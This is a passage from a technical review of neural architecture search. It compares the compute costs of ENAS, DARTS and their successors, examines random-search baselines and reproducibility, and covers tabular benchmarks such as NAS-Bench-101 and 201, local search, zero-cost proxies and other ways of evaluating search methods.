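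Training the large network took about 1,200 GPU-hours. Scoring 16,000 of the smaller networks to fit a model that predicts accuracy took another 40. Each search for a new device then takes almost no computation. Once-for-All needs more computation than ProxylessNAS for a single device, but less in total for three or more. For 40 devices, it needs about 1,200 GPU-hours, compared with about 20,000 for ProxylessNAS. Once-for-All also avoids a weakness of ENAS and DARTS, because users can run the smaller networks with the shared weights. Its search relies on predicted accuracies, but the model that predicts them was fitted to measurements of networks with those same weights.

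### Why the cost fell

The table shows how much compute each search used on CIFAR-10. The error rates are for networks trained with cutout, except for Zoph and Le's network and the one found by progressive search, a method that predicted the accuracy of untested cells.

| Search | Year | How each candidate got its weights | GPU-days | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 2016 | Own training, 50 epochs | 22,400 | 3.65% |
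| NASNet | 2017 | Own training, 20 epochs | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| Progressive search | 2017 | Own training | 225 | 3.41% |
| AmoebaNet-B | 2018 | Own training | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| Random search, 24 cells | 2018 | Own training, 100 epochs | 4 | 3.29% |
| ENAS | 2018 | Shared | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| DARTS, second-order, four runs | 2018 | Shared | 4 | 2.76% |
| P-DARTS | 2019 | Shared | 0.3 | 2.50% |
| PC-DARTS | 2019 | Shared | 0.1 | 2.57% |

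The fall in search time from thousands of GPU-days to less than one came from faster evaluation. ENAS is the clearest example because it kept the same kind of controller and the same learning rule as the earlier Google searches. It also evaluated many more candidates than the NASNet search, which trained 20,000. At the typical setting of 2,000 controller updates per round, 310 rounds of ENAS come to at least 620,000 scored candidates. Each took less than a tenth of a second of GPU time on average, including the training of the shared weights, compared with 2.4 hours for each NASNet candidate.

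Later reductions in compute were of the same kind. PC-DARTS sends only a quarter of each layer's channels through the candidate operations on CIFAR-10 and lets the rest bypass them, which should make the search about four times as fast. The search took 0.1 GPU-days, compared with 0.4 for one first-order DARTS run. Dong and Yang trained one sampled path at a time and finished a search in four GPU-hours, finding a network with an error of 2.82%. They also designed the reduction cell by hand instead of searching for it.

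The search space mattered more for accuracy than for compute. With shared weights, ENAS took longer to search for cells than for whole networks, but the resulting error was lower. Better training also helped. Cutout alone reduced the error of the ENAS network by 0.65 percentage points and that of the NASNet by 0.76. Without Cutout, the best of the 24 random cells would probably have had an error of about 4%. Zoph and Le's search used 5,600 times as many GPU-days and had reached 4.47% before they widened the network by hand.

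People devised all of these ways to reduce computation. Pham's team noticed that earlier searches were discarding trained weights, Liu's team replaced discrete choices with mixtures, and others worked out why the mixtures failed. The search programs could choose operations and connections but could not change how they evaluated candidates.

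## 2019 to 2020: random search matches specialised methods

The papers that introduced ENAS and DARTS compared them with random searches of at most 24 architectures. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much compute as DARTS and the same compute-saving methods for evaluating candidates. Random search then matched ENAS and came close to DARTS. Other groups soon found that a single architecture drawn at random often did about as well as one found by a search.

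### Random search with early stopping and shared weights

Li and Talwalkar tested two kinds of random search on the two DARTS search spaces, one of recurrent cells for Penn Treebank and one of image cells for CIFAR-10. The first kind used ASHA, the early-stopping method for large clusters, to train random architectures for between 1 and 300 epochs. The best quarter of each round advanced to the next. This search evaluated more than 300 recurrent cells and more than 700 image cells.

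The other kind of random search was roughly ENAS without its controller. It trains the shared weights on randomly drawn architectures, then uses those weights to score thousands of random architectures and keeps the best. Following the same procedure as Liu's team, Li and Talwalkar ran the search four times, trained the four resulting architectures from scratch and used the best one in the final test.

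| Search in the DARTS spaces | Penn Treebank: GPU-days | Perplexity | CIFAR-10: GPU-days | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, run by Liu's team | 2 | 59.4 | 4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 2 | 56.4 | 9 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 1.25 | 55.5 | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| ENAS, rerun by Liu's team | 0.5 (one search) | 58.6 | 6 | 2.91% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2 | 55.9 | 10 | 2.78% |

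On Penn Treebank, random search with shared weights had the best result of any automated search up to then, although a hand-designed model had done better, with a perplexity of 54.4. On CIFAR-10, early stopping closed about half of the gap between the older random search and DARTS, and weight sharing closed most of the rest, leaving DARTS's gradient-based search ahead by 0.07 percentage points.

Two details make the CIFAR-10 result less favourable to random search. With the training settings that DARTS used, the four winners from random search with shared weights had an average error of 3.45%. Li and Talwalkar reduced this to 3.03% by training the shared weights for three times as long, widening the network by half, scoring 5,000 candidates per search instead of 1,000 and limiting the size of the training steps. The 9.7 GPU-days do not include the compute used to test these settings. The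 paper also compares an error of 2.85% for random search with early stopping to 2.89% for ENAS, but 2.85% was the best of ten trainings of the same architecture, which averaged 3.03%.

The methods differed mainly in how many candidates they could evaluate with the same compute. Li and Talwalkar estimated that evaluating one image cell took four GPU-hours with full training, 19 minutes with early stopping and less than a minute with shared weights. They proposed that future papers report a "multiple of random search", which is the compute multiplier, but they did not measure it for DARTS.

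### Seeds and reproducibility

Training runs and searches both depend on a seed, a number that starts the computer's random number generator. In training, the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. When Li and Talwalkar repeated their Penn Treebank search with new seeds, the perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5, a larger change than the gap between random search and DARTS. On CIFAR-10 they ran the whole procedure six times, and the errors ranged from 2.85% to 3.00%, with an average of 2.92%. The run in the table was the best of the six. The error for DARTS was 0.14 points below the average.

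Rankings changed during training as well. Li and Talwalkar trained the four image cells from their DARTS rerun for 100 epochs, as long as Liu's team had trained cells before choosing one. The best cell after 100 epochs was the worst of the four after 600.

They also checked 12 papers that introduced new NAS methods at three leading conferences since 2018. To reproduce a result exactly, another group needs the search code, the code that trains and tests the final network, a record of any tuning of that network, and the random seeds. Six papers came with both kinds of code, one with only the code for the final network, and five with neither. None gave the seeds, so nobody could reproduce any of the 12 exactly.

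A looser standard is whether an independent run gives a similar result. DARTS met this standard, with an error of 2.78% in the rerun against a published 2.76%. Li and Talwalkar could not match the published perplexity of ENAS on Penn Treebank, even with the published cell and code. Most of the 12 papers reported only the best architecture, apparently from one search. Li and Talwalkar's own experiments, which included repeats, took several months and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

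### Eight methods on five datasets

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, set search methods an easier test, which was to beat the average architecture in their own search space. For each method they ran eight searches and drew eight architectures at random from the same space. They trained all 16 with that method's own recipe, so neither a better space nor better training could give the search an advantage. Their measure was the relative improvement:

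RI = 100 × (Acc_m − Acc_r) / Acc_r

Here Acc_m is the average accuracy of the architectures the method found, and Acc_r is the average for the random ones. If Acc_r is 80% and Acc_m is 80.8%, RI is 1%.

Yang and colleagues compared eight search methods, including DARTS, ENAS and P-DARTS, with random architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and three smaller photo datasets, of sports, indoor scenes and flowers. The architectures from the search were less accurate than the random ones in 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset. Only P-DARTS was ahead on all five datasets. The results ranged from 2.87% better than random, for StacNAS on CIFAR-100, to 3.44% worse, for ENAS on the same dataset. On CIFAR-10, where designers had tuned most of the methods, seven of the eight were ahead, but by no more than 0.74%. On the other four datasets, 12 of the 32 results were worse than random. None of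 the methods' designers had reported how long the tuning took.

The training recipe affected accuracy much more than the search method did. Yang and colleagues trained eight random architectures from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10 with a series of recipes. The plainest was 600 epochs of ordinary training. The most elaborate lasted 1,500 epochs and added techniques that people had devised: cutout and other image distortions, random removal of paths, an extra output partway through the network, and wider layers. Accuracy was more than three percentage points higher with the elaborate recipe than with the plainest, whereas the largest gain from any search method on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the elaborate recipe, the best of the eight random architectures reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record. Wider layers change the network as well as its training, so not quite all of the improvement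 came from training.

### Why nearly every architecture was good

Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space to find out how much a search could gain. The architectures' accuracies averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. Picking the best of the 214 would therefore have gained only about half a point, on average, over picking one at random.

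The set of operations that DARTS chooses from hardly mattered. Yang and colleagues replaced it with a deliberately worse set, including inefficient 11-by-11 convolutions, and the average accuracy of 56 random architectures fell by only 0.18 points. The number of cells, which people set before the search starts, had a much larger effect. They concluded that the space was so good because of the cell layout, which people had also designed and the search could not change.

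*Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition* (Xie, Kirillov and colleagues, 2019) replaced that layout with random wiring. In the best version, a program arranges 32 nodes in a ring and connects each to the two nearest nodes on either side. It then goes round the ring and, with a probability of 0.75, moves the far end of each connection to a random node. Data flow from lower-numbered nodes to higher-numbered ones. Each node computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies the same type of convolution as every other node and passes on the result.

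Xie and colleagues generated five such networks and reported their average accuracy on ImageNet instead of picking the best. Among networks small enough for a phone, the random ones averaged 74.7%, while the best NASNet reached 74.0%, the DARTS network 73.1% and the best AmoebaNet 75.7%. With about as much computation as ResNet-50, the random networks averaged 79.0%, against 77.1% for ResNet-50. The largest NASNet and AmoebaNet were about a point more accurate than the largest random networks, but they used about 50% more computation and had trained for longer.

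People had chosen the rule that generated the random connections. Xie and colleagues tried several rules with various settings, and average accuracy in shorter training runs ranged from 70.7% to 73.8%. Among networks from the same rule, the standard deviation was usually only 0.2 to 0.4 points. The choice of rule therefore affected accuracy far more than the choice among the networks it produced.

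They explained the success of random search on the older spaces in the same way. For example, every node in a NASNet cell must have exactly two inputs. Restrictions like this rule out most possible networks, and most of those that remain work well. In their view, people had moved from designing individual networks to designing the rules that generate them, so machine learning "has not been automated".

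### An invented example of selection and luck

Suppose the true accuracies of the architectures in a search space average 97%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and changing the seed adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. These numbers are invented but realistic for the DARTS space. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice with different seeds, the accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average. If the noise is normally distributed, this implies a standard deviation of 0.13 × √π / 2 ≈ 0.115 points per run. The measured accuracies of the 214 architectures had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and removing the noise leaves √(0.23² − 0.115²) ≈ 0.2.

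A measured score depends on the architecture's quality and the random seed, so measured scores have a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.224. On average, the highest of ten normally distributed scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 is 2.51 above. The architecture accounts for an average of 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.1²) = 80% of the top score's lead over the mean. The other 20% comes from a lucky seed and, on average, disappears when the same architecture is retrained with a new seed.

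| Procedure | Expected score reported | Expected score on retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Train one random architecture once | 97.00% | 97.00% |
| Train one random architecture ten times, report the best run | 97.15% | 97.00% |
| Train ten random architectures once each, pick the best | 97.34% | 97.28% |
| Train 100 random architectures once each, pick the best | 97.56% | 97.45% |

Training 100 architectures instead of ten improves the winner's true accuracy by only 0.17 points. A guided method with a compute multiplier of 10 could therefore finish 0.17 points ahead of random search after ten runs each. Training each winner once would often fail to reveal this gap, because seeds alone give the difference between two runs a standard deviation of 0.14 points. Similar final scores in a narrow search space are therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally efficient.

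Reporting the best of ten reruns instead of the average adds 0.15 points, nearly as much as the tenfold gain in efficiency, although the network is no better. The gaps were similar in Li and Talwalkar's real CIFAR-10 tests, where the best of ten reruns beat the average by 0.18 points for early stopping, 0.16 for DARTS and 0.14 for random search with shared weights. A paper that compares its own best run with a rival's average can therefore show a lead of this size even when its method is no better.

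Picking the best of ten architectures helps even less when the test is noisier. If the search used an evaluation that takes less compute but has a noise of 0.4 points instead of 0.1, the gain in true accuracy would fall from 0.28 points to 0.14.

### How well shared weights rank candidates

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, found that shared weights were a very noisy way to test architectures. They first ran each search method ten times with different seeds, drew ten random architectures from the same space and trained everything in the same way. On CIFAR-10, the random architectures averaged 96.48% accuracy, compared with 96.62% for DARTS, 96.76% for ENAS and 96.86% for NAO, which searches using a model that predicts performance. A fourth method, BayesNAS, averaged only 95.99%. On Penn Treebank, the random cells had an average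 perplexity of 60.1, slightly better than DARTS and clearly better than NAO, and the best single cell was also random.

Yu and colleagues describe the methods as no better than random selection, which slightly overstates their CIFAR-10 result. In their own statistical test, ENAS and NAO did significantly better than the average random architecture. The lead was less than half a point, however, and the test did not compare them with the best of several random architectures.

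They then asked whether the search methods were missing better architectures or whether no better ones existed. To find out, they needed search spaces in which they knew the true ranking of the architectures. They built one from 32 small recurrent cells and trained each cell ten times, which took about 5,000 GPU-hours. ENAS, DARTS and NAO all failed to find the best cell in any of their ten searches, and DARTS never found one of the top five.

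Yu and colleagues compared the ranking by shared weights with the ranking by full training. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the 32 recurrent cells, tau averaged −0.004, so the shared weights were no better than chance at identifying the better of two cells. For image cells, the researchers used NAS-Bench-101, a published table of test results for about 423,000 cells. Tau fell from 0.441 for cells with three nodes to 0.195 for cells with seven, where the shared weights put about 60% of pairs in the right order.

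Full training does not give a stable ranking either. When Yang and colleagues trained the same 32 architectures with two different seeds, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.48. In *Rethinking Performance Estimation in Neural Architecture Search* (2020), Zheng, Ji and colleagues trained 100 random architectures separately in the small, short set-up that DARTS uses for its search. The Spearman correlation with full training, a different measure from the one Yang and colleagues used, was 0.57. They also found a set-up that took less than half the time and had a correlation of 0.63. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) confirmed that rankings by shared weights vary a lot from one run to the next. These rankings partly followed the true order, but the architecture they put first was unlikely to be a good one.

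To test how well ENAS and NAO choose candidates without noisy scores, Yu and colleagues gave them the true accuracies from the table instead of scores from shared weights. By their calculation, the chance that the best architecture from ten searches would beat the best of ten random draws rose from 7% to 90% for ENAS and from 62% to 92% for NAO. Both strategies could therefore learn to choose well from accurate scores. Looking up those scores takes almost no computation, but in a new space each one would require a full training run, which ENAS was designed to avoid. The experiment also does not give a compute multiplier, because ten searches that learn from many true accuracies have a large advantage over ten random draws.

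### The case for wider search spaces

Supporters of guided search replied that critics had tested it in narrow search spaces and with poorly trained shared weights. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) addressed both points with TuNAS, a more careful implementation of search with shared weights. TuNAS significantly outperformed random search on the full ImageNet data in the ProxylessNAS space, and the gap was much larger in new search spaces.

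Yu and colleagues had already acknowledged that how the shared weights were trained might matter. In 2018 Bender and colleagues had randomly dropped paths from the large network during training, and found a strong correlation on CIFAR-10 between shared-weight scores and the scores of separately trained networks. Yu and colleagues pointed out that ENAS, DARTS and NAO train their weights differently, and that the 2018 study had estimated the correlation from a small sample.

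Random search also fell short of the best possible result on NAS-Bench-101, the table that Yu and colleagues had used. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) responded directly to Li and Talwalkar by running random search on this table. Even after training 2,000 networks, random search averaged 93.66% accuracy, while a perfect choice would have given 94.18%. The difference of about half a point would be a small gain for a user.

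The clearest evidence came from *AutoML-Zero* (2020), which describes a search for complete learning algorithms from scratch, in a space with very little human design. Good algorithms are rare in this space, even for easy tasks. The experiment compared evolution with random search by the share of tested algorithms that were acceptable, which is close to measuring a compute multiplier. As the tasks became harder, evolution "vastly" outperformed random search.

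The two sides disagreed less than it seemed, because the critics had shown that guided search added little in the spaces most researchers used, while the replies showed that it added more in other spaces. Yang and colleagues themselves called for spaces that contain bad networks as well as good ones, because a space that guarantees good results also limits the search to what experts already know. *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search* (2020), a survey from within the field, describes random search as less efficient than guided methods but useful for testing how difficult a space is.

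### A checklist for fair comparisons

Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, turned the criticisms into a checklist. They declined to name flawed papers and suggested that readers open five recent ones at random, where they would very likely find most of the problems. In shortened form, the 14 recommendations are:

1. Release the code that trains the networks.
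2. Release the code for the search method.
3. Release it at once, without waiting to tidy it up.
4. Compare methods on the same data, search space and training code.
5. Change one component at a time to find out which ones matter.
6. Use the same procedure to evaluate every method.
7. Show how performance changes with the compute used.
8. Compare with both random sampling and random search.
9. Repeat each search with different seeds.
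10. Use benchmarks with stored or predicted results where possible.
11. Control other differences, such as hardware and software versions.
12. Report any tuning of the search method's own settings.
13. Report the compute for the whole method from start to finish.
14. Report every other detail of the set-up.

The eighth item distinguishes random sampling from random search, two baselines that papers often confused. Random sampling draws one architecture and returns it, so its expected score is the average of the space. Yang's and Yu's teams used random sampling as their baseline, while Li and Talwalkar used random search. A method that beats only random sampling may still be worse than random search with the same compute. In their 2023 survey, White and colleagues repeat the advice to use both baselines, and *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still calls random search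 a strong baseline.

For the thirteenth item, Lindauer and Hutter give a formula. If a method runs k searches, tests the winner of each and trains the best one in full, the total is

k × (T_search + T_valid) + T_final

where the three times are for one search, one test of a winner and the final training. For DARTS on CIFAR-10, this gives 4 × (1 + 0.25) + 1.5 = 6.5 GPU-days. Tuning counts too. Lindauer and Hutter had more than once heard researchers say that a method needs new settings for each new dataset. In that case, they argue, tuning the search by hand has simply replaced designing the network by hand.

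They also worried that the field might develop methods that worked only on CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank, which most research still used more than 300 papers after Zoph and Le's. They asked for harder benchmarks, because on many existing ones random search already came within half a percentage point of the best possible result.

Few groups had enough compute to follow the whole list, because repeated searches and one-at-a-time changes multiply the number of training runs. The tenth item addresses this problem. If one group trains every architecture in a space and publishes the results, others can replace each training run with a table lookup and repeat a search many times without a GPU. Weight-sharing methods benefit less because they still have to train the large shared network.

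## 2019 to 2023: search spaces in which every answer is known

A tabular benchmark is a published table of results for every architecture in a search space. Researchers can look up an architecture's result instead of training it. Because the table also shows which architecture is best, they can measure how many evaluations a search method needs to find it.

### What the tables contain

Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) built the first large table, *NAS-Bench-101*, using more than 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. The table covers all 423,624 distinct cells with at most seven nodes, nine connections and three kinds of operation. They trained each cell on CIFAR-10 three times at each of four lengths, from 4 to 108 epochs, for a total of about five million training runs. For every run, the table lists the training, validation and test accuracy, the training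 time and the number of weights.

A replayed search works as follows:

1. The search method names a cell and a training length.
2. The table returns the validation accuracy from one of the three runs, picked at random, so the search faces the same noise as a real one.
3. The program adds that run's training time to a running total.
4. When the total reaches a limit, the program looks up the average test accuracy of the cell with the best validation score and compares it with the best in the table, 94.32%.

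*NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) provides a smaller table than NAS-Bench-101 and also suits methods with shared weights, which NAS-Bench-101 cannot test directly. Each cell has six connections with five options each, so there are 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, of which 6,466 are truly different according to *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022). The table covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a smaller version of ImageNet with 120 classes, and gives results after each of 200 epochs.

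The DARTS space contains roughly 10¹⁸ architectures, too many to train. NAS-Bench-301 instead predicts their accuracy, using a set of decision-tree models fitted to a sample of trained networks. *Neural Architecture Search as Multiobjective Optimization Benchmarks* (2022) calls it the first benchmark of its kind. The best architecture in the space remains unknown, and searches on the benchmark are scored on predicted accuracy.

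### Evolution and Bayesian optimisation against random draws

Ying and colleagues ran 500 searches with each of several methods, looking up each network's accuracy in the NAS-Bench-101 table. Training the networks instead would have taken more than 900 TPU-years. Regularised evolution (the Google method that discards the oldest network), SMAC and BOHB overtook random search after about 25 networks and reached its final accuracy about five times sooner. At about 2,000 seconds per network, the time limit allowed random search about 5,000 networks, so the other three needed about 1,000. Their compute multiplier was therefore 1 for accuracies that random search can reach with 25 networks, and about 5 for the accuracy it needs 5,000 networks to reach.

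The other methods gained less. Reinforcement learning overtook random search at about the same point but then improved much more slowly, and TPE did no better than random search. Short runs did not speed up Hyperband and BOHB as they usually do. Ying and colleagues attribute this to short runs ranking the cells differently from long ones.

Dong and Yang ran 500 searches per method on NAS-Bench-201, always searching on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average test accuracy of the cells each method found.

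| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 93.70% | 71.04% | 44.57% |
| BOHB | 93.61% | 70.85% | 44.42% |
| Reinforcement learning | 93.85% | 71.71% | 45.24% |
| Regularised evolution | 93.92% | 71.84% | 45.54% |
| ResNet cell, designed by people | 93.97% | 70.86% | 43.63% |
| Best cell in the table | 94.37% | 73.51% | 47.31% |

On each dataset, evolution closed about a third of the gap between random search and the best cell. On CIFAR-10 it beat random search by 0.22 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.36 points across repeated random searches.

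DARTS did far worse, with 54.30% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in every run, because it filled the cell with skip connections. Dong and Yang note that its settings had been chosen for a different search space.

### The multiplier near the best architecture

Random search through a table of N architectures, without repeats, takes (N + 1)/(r + 1) draws on average to find one of the best r. For NAS-Bench-101, that is about 20 draws for the top 5%, 100 for the top 1% and 212,000 for the single best. These figures are also the highest possible multipliers over random search for each target, because any method needs at least one draw.

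In *Stronger NAS with Weaker Predictors*, Wu, Dai and colleagues (2021) measured how many networks each method trained, on average, before it found the best one. Their method, WeakNAS, starts with 100 random networks on NAS-Bench-101 and fits a simple model that predicts accuracy from a cell's design. It uses the model to rank every untested cell by predicted accuracy, trains 10 drawn at random from the top 100, then refits the model and repeats. Two rival methods, LaNAS and BONAS, also learn from past results. LaNAS repeatedly splits the space into better and worse regions, and BONAS is a form of Bayesian optimisation. Each multiplier below is the average number of networks trained by random search divided by the average for that method.

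| Method | NAS-Bench-101: networks trained | Multiplier | NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-10: networks trained | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 188,140 | 1 | 7,782 | 1 |
| Regularised evolution | 87,403 | 2.2 | 563 | 14 |
| LaNAS | 11,391 | 17 | 247 | 32 |
| BONAS | 1,465 | 128 | – | – |
| WeakNAS | 195 | 964 | 182 | 43 |

For WeakNAS, the multiplier rises steeply with the target score. Its first 100 networks are random, so the multiplier is 1 for any score that random search reaches within 100 networks. Random search averaged 93.64% after 2,000 networks. WeakNAS was at 93.42% after 100 networks and 94.10% after 150, so it needed between 100 and 150 networks to pass random search's score, a multiplier of between 13 and 20. The best cell scores only 0.68 points above 93.64%, but the multiplier for finding it is 964. *Optimal Transport Kernels for Sequential and Parallel Neural Architecture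 Search* (2020) puts the training time of one such network at about 0.7 GPU-hours. At that rate, finding the best cell takes random search about 5,500 GPU-days and WeakNAS about six.

Evolution does not follow this pattern, and its estimates vary. Wu and colleagues' figures give a multiplier of 2.2 for finding the best cell in NAS-Bench-101. The speed-ups reported in *GPNAS* (2021) imply 1.7, and those in *Accuracy Prediction with Non-neural Model for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) imply 2.8. The highest is 9.3, from *A Generic Graph-based Neural Architecture Encoding Scheme for Predictor-based NAS* (2020), where random search needed 220,400 networks and evolution 23,700. Both counts are medians, so a few very long searches would affect them much less than they would affect averages. The groups may also have chosen different settings for evolution.

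The multiplier of 964 probably overstates what a user would gain, for three reasons. The first is that a search can train the best cell without recognising it. Even after 2,000 networks, the cell that WeakNAS picked averaged 94.26%, below the best cell's 94.32%, which suggests that some searches trained the best cell but chose another that happened to score higher in validation.

The target is also very narrow. Ying and colleagues found 11 other cells whose average accuracy was within two standard errors of the best cell's. Random search needs about 33,000 draws to find one of these 12 cells, compared with about 212,000 to find the single best one.

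The third reason is tuning. Wu and colleagues compared several versions of WeakNAS on NAS-Bench-101 itself, and Ying and colleagues tuned nearly all their methods on the table before comparing them. These trials take almost no computation when the results are already known, but on a new problem each would be a full search. Dong and Yang foresaw a worse form of this, in which designers build knowledge of the winning cell into their methods, and asked users not to favour or penalise particular operations.

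Still, much of the gain comes from choosing better experiments. When Wu and colleagues fitted a model once to 2,000 random networks, it picked a cell with an average accuracy of 93.92%. When they refitted the model during the search, the average reached 94.18% after 200 networks. Both versions used full training results and the same search space, so the difference comes from which networks they trained.

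### Local search

Local search, a much simpler method, does nearly as well in these spaces. It starts from a random architecture, evaluates every architecture that differs by one operation or connection, moves to the best of these, and stops when no neighbour is better. It suits NAS-Bench-101 because similar cells tend to have similar accuracy. Ying and colleagues found this similarity between cells up to about six changes apart, and 35% of the space lies within six changes of one of the top cells.

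White, Nolen and Savani (2020), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, gave local search and four other methods 300 evaluations each and repeated every search 200 times. On NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-301, local search performed about as well as Bayesian optimisation. When they removed most of the noise by averaging the stored or predicted scores for each architecture, local search beat all the other methods.

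When local search started from each of the 15,625 cells in NAS-Bench-201, 47.4% of the searches reached the best cell using averaged scores, compared with 6.7% using scores from single runs. Noise creates false peaks where the search stops too soon, and the number of these stopping points rose from 21 with averaged scores to 55 with single-run scores.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the multiplier. Each cell has 6 × 4 = 24 neighbours and a search took about five steps, so one search evaluates some 120 to 150 cells. With scores averaged over three runs, 47.4% of searches succeed, so finding the best cell takes about 300 evaluations. Random search takes about 7,800, so the multiplier is about 26. With single-run scores, finding the best cell takes about 2,000 evaluations and the multiplier falls to about 4. Averaging triples the training per cell, but it still reduces the total from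 about 2,000 training runs to about 900, roughly as much as a better search method might have.

Local search is a poor choice when very few evaluations are allowed, because it uses the first ones on the neighbours of one random cell. Cassimon and colleagues found that random search was ahead of it on NAS-Bench-101 below 50 evaluations. They also found that a random walk, which keeps making random changes regardless of the scores, did much better than random search too. The random walk's lead cannot come from learning, so some of other methods' advantage over random search may also come from how they sample the space.

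The advantage also depends on the aim. In *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search*, Den Ottelander, Dushatskiy and colleagues (2020) searched for networks that were both accurate and small. On NAS-Bench-101, random search, local search and two evolutionary methods differed negligibly. The team then built its own tables of some 200,000 networks, each with 14 positions to fill. On these, random search was clearly the worst, and local search nearly matched the best evolutionary method. Random draws rarely produce a small network, because most of its positions must be empty. With three options per position, the chance of drawing the smallest network is 1 in 3¹⁴, about 1 in 4.8 million.

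### The 2020 black-box optimisation challenge

While architecture researchers were debating whether guided search helped at all, Bayesian optimisation clearly won a competition on tuning ordinary hyperparameters. The winner did as well as random search with about 121 times as many draws. Turner and colleagues wanted to persuade researchers to change how they tuned hyperparameters. A survey of papers at two leading conferences had found that most authors tuned them, but only 6% or 7% used anything other than manual tuning, grids or random search.

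Of the 65 teams, 61 beat random search on 60 problems they had never seen, and all of the top 20 used a statistical model of past results. Among the ready-made programs, TuRBO, which fits its model to a small region around the best point so far, had a multiplier of 21.5. TPE had 3.7, and programs based on evolution had between 1.2 and 2.3. Evolution generally needs thousands of evaluations, far more than the contest allowed.

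Combining methods helped more than refining any one of them. A team from Nvidia took half of its suggestions from TuRBO and half from another free program, which had a multiplier of 16.5 on its own. The combination had a multiplier of 94. The gain came mostly from avoiding failures. TuRBO alone had a slightly better median score than the combination, but on some problems it occasionally made little progress, which lowered its average.

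These results agree with the architecture studies when both are measured the same way. Each multiplier in the contest is measured at the score that program reached, and random search takes very long to reach high scores. It needs about 2,800 draws to match TuRBO, and more than five times as many to match the winner, which scored less than five points higher. Most critics of NAS had instead compared final accuracy, where even a large saving in evaluations can look small. On NAS-Bench-101, WeakNAS finished only 0.6 points ahead of random search after 2,000 networks, although it had needed at most 150 networks to match random search's final score.

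The contest's search spaces contained many poor settings, whereas *BRP-NAS* (2020) describes the DARTS space as so dense with good networks that random search did about as well as gradient-based search. The contest's programs also received the actual validation score of every configuration, while ENAS and DARTS relied on scores estimated with shared weights, which often put networks in the wrong order.

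Prior knowledge raised the scores further. The organisers had hidden the names of the hyperparameters to stop programs from reusing settings from earlier problems. When they reran the contest with the names visible, several teams that started from such settings improved greatly, and a different team came first.

### Scoring networks without training them

The tables also made it easy to test zero-cost proxies, which score a network before any training, usually from a single batch of images. NASWOT, one of the best known, gives a network a higher score the more differently it responds to different images. Others measure how strongly the output depends on each weight. A score takes seconds, so a program can rank thousands of candidates in the time it takes to train one.

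Later comparisons found that a much simpler score, the number of weights or the number of operations per image, often ranked networks about as well. Results in NAS-Bench-101 suggest that this is largely because networks with more weights have more 3-by-3 convolutions. A 3-by-3 convolution has nine times as many weights as a 1-by-1 convolution, and replacing a 3-by-3 with a 1-by-1 lowers accuracy by 1.16 points on average. However, size is a poor guide to the very best design, since the top cell in the table is not the one that needs the most computation.

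A proxy also has to be judged against very short training. Zheng and colleagues trained small networks from the DARTS space for 10 epochs on shrunken images, which took about five minutes of GPU time per network. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.50 with the ranking from full training.

Results from the tables may not carry over to larger spaces. *Construction of Hierarchical Neural Architecture Search Spaces based on Context-free Grammars* (Schrodi, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) extended the NAS-Bench-201 space to about 10⁴⁴⁶ architectures by letting the search change the layout of the whole network. Zero-cost proxies and evolution did not do particularly well there. A form of Bayesian optimisation designed for the space did well, beating earlier results on the small ImageNet by about five points with the same training procedure. No search method could have gained as much in the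 original space, where the best cell is only 2.7 points better than random search's average result.

### Unfamiliar tasks

Most of these tables concern small photographs, for which people had spent years designing good networks. NAS-Bench-360 tests search methods on ten varied tasks, including the control of artificial limbs, protein folding and astronomical images. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) lists results for a standard image network used without search, a variant of DARTS called GAEA DARTS, and networks that experts designed for each task.

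GAEA DARTS beat the standard network on seven of the ten tasks but beat the expert designs on only three. On images projected onto a sphere, its error was 48%, compared with 86% for the standard network and 67% for the expert design. But on the artificial-limb task, its error was 18%, compared with 7% for the standard network and 9% for the expert design. An evolutionary search that started from the standard network and could change it much more freely also beat that network on seven tasks and the expert designs on three.

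Jeong and colleagues copied these figures for the older methods from earlier papers, rather than measuring them again, to compare with their own system. That system uses a language model to design the search space, and it did best on eight of the ten tasks. They argue that the tables encouraged researchers to keep working on the same narrow kind of image problem. NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201 are still used, for instance as test problems for new forms of Bayesian optimisation in *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025).

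## Which machine-found designs came into use

Benchmark tables such as NAS-Bench-101 show whether a search can find the best design in a search space, but not whether people would use that design. A machine-found network comes into use only if it beats the networks people are designing at the same time, and still does so when other groups implement it and when it is made larger. Several networks for phones and image recognition did this. In language modelling, people designed the main architecture, the Transformer, and searches have mostly adjusted or trimmed it.

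### Networks for phones

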